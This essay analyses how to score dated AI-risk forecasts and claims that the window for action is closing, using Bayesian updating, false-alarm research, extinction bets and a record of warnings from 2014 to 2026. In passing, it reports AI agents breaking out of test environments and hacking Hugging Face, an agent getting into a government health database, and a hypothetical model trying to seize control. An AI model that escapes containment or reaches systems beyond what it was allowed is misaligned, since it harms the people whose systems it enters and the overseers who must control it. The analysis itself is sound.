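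Quiet years do add up. The table assumes that both forecasters repeat their figures every year and that the listener learns nothing else.

| Quiet years so far | Trust in the one-in-three forecaster | Trust in the 5% forecaster | Listener's own forecast for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 1 | 41% | 59% | 17% |
| 3 | 26% | 74% | 12% |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | 9% |
| 10 | 3% | 97% | 6% |

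The listener's forecast is an average of the two, weighted by how much the listener trusts each, and it falls by half after five years without a catastrophe. Anyone who still says "one in three" by then needs new evidence that outweighs those five years.

Claims about takeover are harder to test because they involve smaller probabilities. If one forecast gives a 10% risk of takeover each year and another gives no risk, a year without a takeover is 90% likely under the first and certain under the second. Such a year therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the first forecast by only 0.9, and a listener who thought it 50% likely to be right should lower that to 47%. From the same starting point, it would take about 22 such years to reach odds of ten to one against the first forecast (0.9²² ≈ 0.1).

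Even that assumes each year is an independent test, which is doubtful. A single cause, such as AI being too weak to take over, may keep it harmless for several years and then disappear, so those years are little evidence about later ones. Christiano's estimate of roughly 10% was also for one particular year, so it can be tested only once, not 22 times.

Kat Woods wrote *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* about people who treat a low-probability warning as a failed prediction when the event doesn't happen. After a quiet year, she advises asking what the probability is now and whether it is high enough to justify precautions. But a forecaster could use this defence forever. Katja Grace accepts this in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* and proposes scoring many predictions by the same person or movement. A forecaster whose 10% events happen about 10% of the time deserves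 attention even if the latest one didn't happen. For AI, that means scoring forecasts of events more common than takeovers, such as agents escaping from tests or models reaching a stated level of skill.

### Testing a window claim after its date

A year without catastrophe is very weak evidence about whether it has become too late to act. If a campaigner claims that a pause will stop being workable at the end of 2027, superintelligence could easily be absent in January 2028 whether or not the campaigner was right. To test the claim, we would have to check whether companies or governments could still pause and whether pausing would still achieve its aim.

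Climate deadlines show how people confuse the two tests. In 2018 the United Nations' climate panel reported that keeping global warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners and newspapers shortened this to "twelve years to save the planet", which sounds like a date for the end of the world. If no catastrophe had happened by 2031, that wouldn't refute the panel, because its deadline was for the cuts and much of the damage would come later. The relevant test would be whether 1.5 °C was still achievable. Even if it was too late for that target, limiting warming to 2 °C might still be possible.

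Some claimed windows for acting on AI can be checked fairly directly. For the treaty that Scher and his colleagues proposed, inspectors could try to find a hidden cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Jurkovic's deadline can't be checked that way. He wants a pause by November 2027 partly to leave enough time for alignment, and nobody may know for years how much time alignment needs. In January 2028 his claim would still be untested, and neither he nor his critics could fairly say they had been proved right.

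Window claims can also be probabilistic. If someone gave an option a 30% chance of being lost within the year, they gave it a 70% chance of surviving. If it survives, the odds of their claim relative to the claim that the option was in no danger are multiplied by 0.7. That is weak evidence against their claim, though stronger than the evidence a year without a takeover provides against a 10% takeover risk.

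A campaigner who said that a pause would be useless after 2027 should either stop asking for one in 2028 or admit the mistake. They might reply that a late pause is worse than an early one but still better than nothing. That may well be true, but it is a different claim, and they should have made it the first time.

### Deadlines that only move

Between 1980 and 1995, Leland Jensen, who led a small Bahá'í sect, set twenty dates for Armageddon or for smaller disasters leading up to it. If a leader replaces every failed date with a new one, no outcome can count against the prophecy. A campaigner who announces each December that the next year is the last chance does the same thing, even if the first announcement was reasonable.

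A receding date isn't always a sign of this, though. A median date based on a constant yearly chance moves back a year after every year without catastrophe, as Colbourn's 10% deadline does. But confidence in the one-in-three rate should fall, as the table shows.

We have to look at how the forecaster changes the date. Publishing the old forecast beside the new one and explaining what they learned is a good sign. It also helps if their dates sometimes move earlier as well as later, for reasons outsiders can check. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later and then earlier within about a year, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep the deadline always in the near future.

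Refusing to give a date avoids the embarrassment of being wrong but makes the warning less useful. A commenter on Grace's post complained that the fear of looking wrong encourages people to give no timetable. Another replied that listeners should treat someone who makes only vague predictions as a useless predictor from the start. That seems right for forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone warning about a lead time may not need to give an arrival date, but does need to say how long the action takes.

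### Three excuses

People whose predicted dates have passed often say that the warning worked, that the forecast assumed no slowdown and there was one, or that survivors never observe extinction. Each can be a good explanation, but each needs different evidence.

A disaster that people prevent looks much like one that was never going to happen. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) describes an evacuation in Wellington that year, when forecasters expected a powerful swell to flood homes on the coast. Hundreds of people left, the damage was limited, and critics asked whether the authorities had overreacted. The danger was real and the warning was sensible, since one buoy measured a wave of about 10 metres. But the houses stayed dry by luck, because moving people doesn't stop water.

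A warning worked, then, only if people did something capable of preventing the disaster, and did it in time. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages, made a claim in 1954 that fails this test. She had predicted a great flood for 21 December. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) recounts that when the flood didn't come, she announced that her group had spread so much light that it had been called off.

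The excuse that warnings prevented a catastrophe would be credible if a company had held back an AI model because of them and then found, in a sealed test, that the model tried to seize control of its surroundings. It would be weak if a careless rival had released an equally capable model without harm. For hazards, Eaves and colleagues propose a public review after each event, covering what people knew, what they decided and whether it helped. Such reviews would suit AI as well.

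**The forecast assumed no slowdown.** This excuse is legitimate if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand and companies really did slow down. The forecast is then void, and the forecaster gets neither blame nor credit for it. A partial slowdown voids only part of the forecast. Suppose companies stopped for four months of the year and worked at full speed for eight. If the risk per month of work is constant, the one-in-three forecaster would have given those eight months a (2/3)^(8/12), or 76%, chance of passing quietly. The listener's trust should then fall from 50% to 44%, instead of to 41% as it would after a full year at full speed.

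A forecaster who says a date passed safely because people acted needs an estimate of how many months of delay the action caused, preferably from somebody else. Forecasters could make disputes over this rarer by also giving an unconditional forecast that allows for the chance of a slowdown, as Christiano did for takeover. Otherwise, somebody who says "unless we act" can attribute every miss to whatever small action people took.

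Anyone who looks back at old extinction warnings will find that none came true, because if one had, nobody would be left to look. On this argument, we would observe our own survival whether the risk had been high or low, so it is not evidence either way.

Philosophers disagree about whether that follows. In John Leslie's well-known counterexample, a firing squad of expert marksmen all miss their prisoner. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Survival therefore seems to be evidence, and if it is, the ordinary factor of 0.9 applies.

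Even if the excuse is entirely right, it helps the person making it very little. It replaces 0.9 with 1, so a quiet year leaves the risk estimate unchanged. It also applies only to events that leave no survivors. People would still be around to notice the arrival of superintelligence, a stolen model or a takeover with survivors, so it can't excuse a failed forecast of any of these. Someone who relies on it should look for evidence in smaller accidents, which people survive. If the risk of extinction is high, there should usually be many near misses first, although a sudden jump in AI's abilities could come without them.

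### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who wins an ordinary bet on human extinction can't collect. The economist Bryan Caplan solved this by having the optimist pay first, so the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted extinction. In January 2017 he gave Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

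This is really a loan that the pessimist doesn't expect to repay, so interest rates matter. If the pessimist repays *k* times the original sum after *T* years, and could otherwise borrow at a real interest rate *r*, the chance of extinction at which they break even is

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* ÷ *k*

For Yudkowsky, *k* is 2 and *T* is 13. At 3% interest, he breaks even if he gives extinction a 27% chance, well below the 50% that "double or nothing" might suggest. At 5.5%, he breaks even if he gives extinction no chance. Outsiders therefore can't infer his probability of extinction directly from the bet.

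Colbourn's bet on the same date is more informative. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Caplan says he has paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, the chance of extinction must be about 44% for Colbourn to break even at 3% interest.

Colbourn has a larger bet that ends sooner. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the other bettor gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to the other bettor or an organisation of that bettor's choice. The other bettor put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million and wanted the money for animal welfare. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to lead to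 doom.

The problem with such bets is repayment. A pessimist who expects to die has little reason to save, so the optimist may want collateral. But as one commenter pointed out, if Colbourn has to lock away $20,000 to receive $10,000, he would do better to give $10,000 of his own money to PauseAI. The bet helps the pessimist only if the optimist trusts the pessimist to repay without collateral. Colbourn has discussed other bets of a similar size and found it hard to guarantee that he would pay.

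Caplan also argues that people who really expected doom would borrow as much as possible to enjoy their last years. This is a fair challenge to someone who puts the chance of doom at 90%, but not to most people who are worried about AI. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance in the next year breaks even on a one-year loan at about 11% interest. Colbourn said that the only loans he could get were backed by cryptocurrency and had interest rates of around 10%. At that rate, someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction would gain almost nothing by borrowing and would have a 90% chance of having to repay the debt.

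People can avoid the problem of collecting by betting on something that should happen before a catastrophe. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Its members might want better odds, because money would be worth less to them in a boom that makes everyone rich, and nothing if extinction comes first.

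Either side could also collect on a bet about the window for action, such as whether a government will order a halt to new data centres by a given date. The extinction bets are much worse tests of who is right. Colbourn will probably owe €20,000 on New Year's Day 2028, but someone who put the risk for 2027 at 10% should hardly have changed their mind.

### Whether missed dates cost credibility

A warning can be sensible and still make people less willing to listen to the next one. Grace argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth putting up with 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. A commenter replied that the neighbours who have to come running when the shepherd calls may think an attack is only ten times as bad. They will stop coming long before the shepherd stops calling, and then nobody will help when there is a wolf. Warnings about AI have the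 same problem, because the people who give them rarely bear most of the burden of a pause.

The best evidence on how people react to false alarms comes from tornado warnings. About three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), and researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared tornadoes in different parts of the country from 1986 to 2004. Expected deaths were 12–29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

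Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they didn't seem to know their county had more. Nearly two-thirds of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. It is hard to see how people could lose trust because of errors they haven't noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and found that a county's actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people protected themselves.

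Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can assign the false alarms at random. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), people in Britain decided over ten imaginary seasons how many points to spend on protection from extreme weather. Some saw accurate forecasts, with a 14% chance of a false alarm each season, and others saw forecasts with a 47% chance. The group with more false alarms spent less after a warning. But this effect was small compared with that of the risk stated in the forecast, and people still spent more when that risk was higher.

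LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide when to salt a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but adding a probability to the forecast helped people make better decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. A study of volcano warnings, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, likewise reports that people stop complying fastest when they see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep turning out wrong.

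These findings don't show how much credibility AI researchers would lose after a quiet 2027. A tornado warning comes from one official agency, is over within hours and requires only a few minutes in a basement, while AI warnings come from many people who disagree, take years to test and call for sacrifices worth billions. People might forgive fewer mistakes when each one costs so much. The advice to state a probability seems more likely to apply to AI, because it addresses a confusion that isn't specific to weather. After a quiet year, a forecast of "one chance in three within a year" will be more credible than "we have a year left".

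*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect to be blamed. In one study, 500 AI researchers considered two risks from AI that were equally important to prepare for, and worried more about being criticised for warning of the severe but unlikely one. The fear is partly justified, since even judges and lawyers thought a warning less justifiable when the danger didn't happen. People who gave warnings received less blame if they had said how unlikely the danger was. This evidence is closer to AI than the tornado studies are, but it measures reactions to imaginary cases rather than a lasting loss of influence.

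Campaigns against nuclear war and climate change have kept public attention for decades although their worst predictions haven't come true. These examples are limited evidence that warnings about AI can do the same, because movements that lost their audience are easier to forget.

The same bias affected research on failed prophecies. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Festinger, Riecken and Schachter reported that Dorothy Martin's followers believed more strongly after the flood failed to come and began trying to recruit others. The book shaped the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns how people deal with evidence that contradicts their beliefs. But Kelly found in newly opened archives that the group had been recruiting energetically before the date and soon fell apart afterwards. Martin disowned the prophecy. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority, and Martin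 wrote her message about the cancelled flood only after he came back into the house and declared that his doubts were gone.

The companion article *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that most groups in the published case studies collapsed after a failed prophecy, and that scholars had overlooked many others because dead groups are hard to find. The historian Aaron Gulyas partly disagrees. He told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and her closest followers dropped the flood prophecy but became more committed to UFOs in general.

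Critics who compare AI warnings to doomsday cults usually have the 1956 story in mind, and expect believers to become more fervent after each missed date. Kelly's work removes much of the support for that expectation. It doesn't show how AI researchers will react either, because Martin's followers were a handful of people who trusted one woman's visions, while the November forecasts are probabilities based largely on measurements that others can dispute. If the comparison holds at all, a quiet 2027 might lead many people to give up on AI safety, which would be a mistake if the risk had fallen only as much as the arithmetic suggests.

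## What happened to dated warnings, 2014 to 2026

The dates in some well-known warnings about AI have passed. Elon Musk wrote in 2014 that serious danger was at most ten years away. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, and in October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months. A forecast by David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and a call for international "red lines" that AI must not cross are both dated to the end of 2026. Musk and Dalrymple were predicting events, while the other three warnings were mainly demands for action.

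### Dates for danger

Musk made his prediction in November 2014, in a comment on Edge.org. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote, with an outer limit of "10 years at most." He said he wasn't "crying wolf about something I don't understand". The comment soon disappeared from the site, but the LessWrong post *Musk on AGI timeframes* preserved it. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that his spokespeople had confirmed the comment, and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reported that he had meant it to stay private. The surviving copies differ slightly in wording but give the same timeframes.

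This is an arrival claim about danger, and the dates were November 2019 and November 2024. It is hard to score because Musk didn't explain what would count as "seriously dangerous". He could also have meant only that a risk would exist, which no outcome could have disproved. But "10 years at most" sounds like a limit on when the event would happen, and on that reading he was wrong. Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on 31 October 2024, just as his ten years were ending. It judged that the best models still gave people only a little more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than existing software and the internet did, though the help was growing quickly. Anthropic was asking for regulation and had no obvious reason to play the danger down.

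Something closer to Musk's fear happened later. He had doubted that companies could stop bad superintelligences "from escaping into the Internet". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environments and hacked Hugging Face. That was about 20 months after Musk's outer limit and more than six years after his inner one. The agents weren't superintelligent either, so even a generous reader should count the forecast as a miss. Because "at most" left no room for doubt, the miss should hurt Musk's credibility more than if he had said "one chance in three".

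Musk doesn't seem to have explained publicly why his date passed. He kept warning about AI, though, and Shani Murray of the University of California, Irvine, names him among the signers of the 2023 letter.

Dalrymple made a narrower forecast, telling the Guardian that by late 2026 AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development work, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (5 January 2026). He expected a "further acceleration of capabilities" to follow, as AI improved the mathematics and computer science behind it. He also warned, without giving a date, that the time to prepare was running out and that civilisation was "sleepwalking" into the change. His longest-range forecast was that within five years, by January 2031, machines would do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people.

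Whether AI can automate a day of research depends on how reliable it has to be. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported on METR's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. If a software task counts as a day's work and half the attempts may fail, AI had probably met Dalrymple's standard within two months. An employer who doesn't want to check the work needs much higher reliability. Research also involves deciding what to try, and when Epoch AI tested this ability later in the year, models did badly at inventing methods they hadn't seen.

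His prediction of acceleration looks better. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. But Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up a month earlier, so he may have been right about only one of the two companies. The forecast period ends in a few weeks.

*AI 2027* contained many more checkable predictions, and in February 2026 two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, graded the ones about 2025. They compared the real pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the scenario, so 100% meant on schedule and 50% meant half as fast. Their overall score was about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July as more data came in. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the category averages more informative.

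Progress was surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it actually rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, a level that companies reached in June in the scenario.

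One of the scores depends on which curve counts as the forecast. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. This length grew 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path in the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they published, which contained an error. Most of the predictions that couldn't be scored with a number held up well. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would impress people in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks and struggle to find users, which Lifland and Kokotajlo judged correct.

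*AI 2027* shows AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that progress would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In February, AI's effect on the speed of research was one of the measures behind the scenario, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. By November, it was five months ahead, according to Lifland and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the 65% grade, which covered many measures in 2025 rather than one in late 2026. The five-month lead is also less certain, because there might be no lead at all if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

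The writers graded their own predictions, which gave them a reason to be generous, but they published each one with its result in a spreadsheet. The scenario's date for humans losing control is still a year away.

### Deadlines for action

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the companies didn't agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The letter gave no date for a catastrophe and no date after which a pause would be useless, though the six months are easy to mistake for a forecast. The request failed, but the letter contained no dated prediction that could be proved wrong when September 2023 passed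 quietly.

Of the five claims, the early-work claim is closest to the letter's, because the signatories wanted rules in place before companies built stronger models. They quoted OpenAI's remark that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now."

Companies didn't pause and kept improving their models. Anthropic reports that the best score on the hardest section of GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% the following September, close to the 81.2% that human experts get. No later event can settle whether a pause would have helped. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. That is a good argument about research, but it is weaker about institutions, because the signatories also wanted outside audits, new regulators and clear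 rules on who pays for harm caused by AI. In November 2026, governments and companies meeting in Paris were still promising to work on audits and liability, and could have used the extra three and a half years.

The Future of Life Institute later replaced the fixed period with conditions. In September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed, about four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. Because the demand has no deadline, it can't be discredited by a date passing, but it also gives governments no guidance on how soon to act.

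In October 2024, Anthropic made a window claim with a clear date. It wrote that governments "should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months" because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast." The eighteen months ended in April 2026.

Anthropic's warning was about losing the chance to be "proactive". It feared that governments that waited would write hasty, badly designed rules that held back useful AI and still failed to prevent harm. Governments could still regulate after April 2026, but they might no longer be able to do so calmly. The company wanted developers to publish their safety policies and test results, with some way to check that these were accurate and incentives to make the policies good. It preferred a federal law but saw state laws as a backstop, because it doubted that Congress would act quickly enough.

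Doubts about Congress were justified. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so the backstop partly worked. But in its 2026 policy framework, Anthropic still asked Congress not to override state laws unless it enacted a rigorous federal regime. Two months after the deadline, the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* again urged policymakers to engage with the issues "now". Urging action after the deadline is reasonable if late rules are better than none, but that is a weaker claim than saying the window is closing.

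Later incidents give the 2024 claim some support. The breakout at OpenAI came three months after the deadline. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, that same day. Governments were reacting to events, as Anthropic had feared. But they could still act before anything much worse happened, and so far their response has been weak more often than hasty. The claim that it would be too late for careful prevention by April 2026 is therefore unproven.

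The same post repeats an older forecast that has been more accurate. In about late 2023, Anthropic warned that models might pose real risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years, meaning by late 2025 or late 2026. The timing was good for cyberattacks. The evidence on weapons is less direct, but the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that by 2025 OpenAI rated the biological risk from its newest models as high and Anthropic rated the risk from its own as medium. Anthropic had said only that models "might" pose these risks, which is easy to satisfy, so the forecast deserves less credit than a firm prediction would.

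### Red lines by the end of 2026

The last of the five deadlines is 31 December 2026. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines "by the end of 2026" and to have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. Two nonprofits run the campaign, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. They don't endorse a particular list, but their examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building AI that can copy itself without human permission. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and Kokotajlo.

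This is mainly a claim about when it becomes too late to act. The text reads, "Governments must act decisively before the window for meaningful intervention closes," and the organisers explain that waiting could leave less room to intervene, "both technically and politically". But they also base part of the urgency on a forecast, citing experts whose median date for AI that can copy itself and spread across the internet is 2027.

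The organisers' plan was much more modest than their demand. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would announce talks on a binding treaty. Either step would only begin work on a treaty. An enforceable agreement within 15 months was never likely, even with enthusiastic governments, because treaties take a long time. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the organisers' models, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997.

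The campaign found some common ground in its first six months, when the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation, came up at each of the six workshops it held in five countries. But in September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for agreed red lines, as reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that month, leaders of more than 20 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes that they proposed only to examine creating an international oversight body, and that neither the United States nor China had signed.

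The American government opposes global governance of AI. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That month Trump also got several technology executives to sign an agreement based mostly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

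The Paris declaration of 9 November came closest to what the campaign wanted. Developers promise in it to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, the defining feature of a red line, and CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

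Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked for a global framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His request was separate from the red lines campaign's, so its organisers didn't move their date. But his deadline suggests that the head of the UN doesn't expect a global agreement by New Year.

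With less than four weeks left, the full demand will almost certainly fail. The smaller goal is just possible, because some of the countries that signed in September or in Paris could still announce talks. Neither result will show whether the window claim was true. That depends on whether an agreement made in 2027 or 2028 can still be enforced and can still prevent the harms the organisers had in mind.

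### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2026 several forecasters who take AI risk seriously made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. On 14 January, Cotra predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was then about five hours. It had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate it would reach somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up, so her median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40.

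Seven weeks later she wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from 5 hours for the previous record holder, which came out two and a half months earlier. At that rate, the figure was doubling about every two months. With ten months to go, she no longer thought it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

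Cotra's original forecast hadn't strictly failed by March, since 12 hours is below 24. The measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. She expected METR to struggle to write harder ones in time, so her forecast may never be scored exactly, even if she was clearly right to abandon it.

The AI Futures Project's error was larger. In August its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study in November. If a rival forecaster had given that result a 30% chance, a listener's trust in the rival relative to the Project should rise by a factor of at least 7.5. A quiet year raises trust in a 5% forecast relative to Shlegeris's one-in-three forecast by a factor of only 1.4. One surprise like November's can therefore outweigh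 several quiet years, if METR's estimate is about right.

Forecasters can also overestimate AI's progress on one measure while underestimating it on another. In a survey about AI in 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo use for comparison, respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same respondents predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

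Fewer predictions by sceptics have expired, mainly because sceptics tend to name distant dates or none. When the author Byron Reese answered Musk's comment in the magazine Entrepreneur, he put the kind of AI seen in films "a century or more away". Karpathy estimated in October 2025 that useful AI agents would take another decade, so his prediction does not expire until 2035.

On a conference panel that Yudkowsky described in 2017, one panellist was confident that AI wouldn't score 80 or 90% on a test of understanding ambiguous sentences within two years. The prediction held, but by the end of 2019 models were scoring about 90%. Another sceptical forecast, which Abramovitch made in January, put the chance of AGI in 2026 below 10%. It expires this month, probably without AGI having arrived. But Colbourn had put the chance at about 10%, so the result will barely favour one forecast over the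 other.

### The record so far

The five warnings are prominent, named a date or a period, and have their wording on record. Most of the other forecasts were later graded or corrected by the people who made them. This isn't a random sample. People remember a warning because somebody famous made it or because it was badly wrong, and they forget hundreds of cautious forecasts that were roughly right. Forecasters who publish their mistakes are probably also more careful than those who don't.

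There are too few cases to estimate a success rate. If five independent forecasts had come due and one had been right, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 1% to 72%, so the forecasters could be nearly always wrong or usually right. Fewer than five have come due, because the pause letter made no forecast and two of the other dates haven't quite arrived. The cases also aren't independent. Musk signed the pause letter, Kokotajlo signed the call for red lines, and METR's measurements determine the scores of several of the forecasts from 2026.

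| Warning or forecast | Date | Arrival forecast | Window claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014 | November 2019, or November 2024 at most | Missed, though he didn't define the danger | None |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Immediately, for at least six months | None | None with a date; companies didn't pause |
| Anthropic's statement, 2024 | Real risks by late 2025 or late 2026; government action by April 2026 | Right about cyberattacks, less clear for weapons | Unproven; governments are reacting to incidents but can still prevent worse ones |
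| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Late 2026 | Met for some software tasks, doubtful for research as a whole | No date, so no score |
| Call for red lines, 2025 | End of 2026 | Cites a median of 2027 for self-copying AI, not yet due | Untested; the demand itself will almost certainly fail |
| *AI 2027*, predictions for 2025 | End of 2025 | Too fast, with progress at about 65–75% of the predicted pace | None |
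| Cotra, January 2026 | End of 2026 | Too slow, by her own account in March | None |
| AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, August 2026 | November 2026 | Too slow, if METR's estimate is right | None |
| Conference panellist on ambiguous sentences | Two years | Right, but models passed the mark soon afterwards | None |
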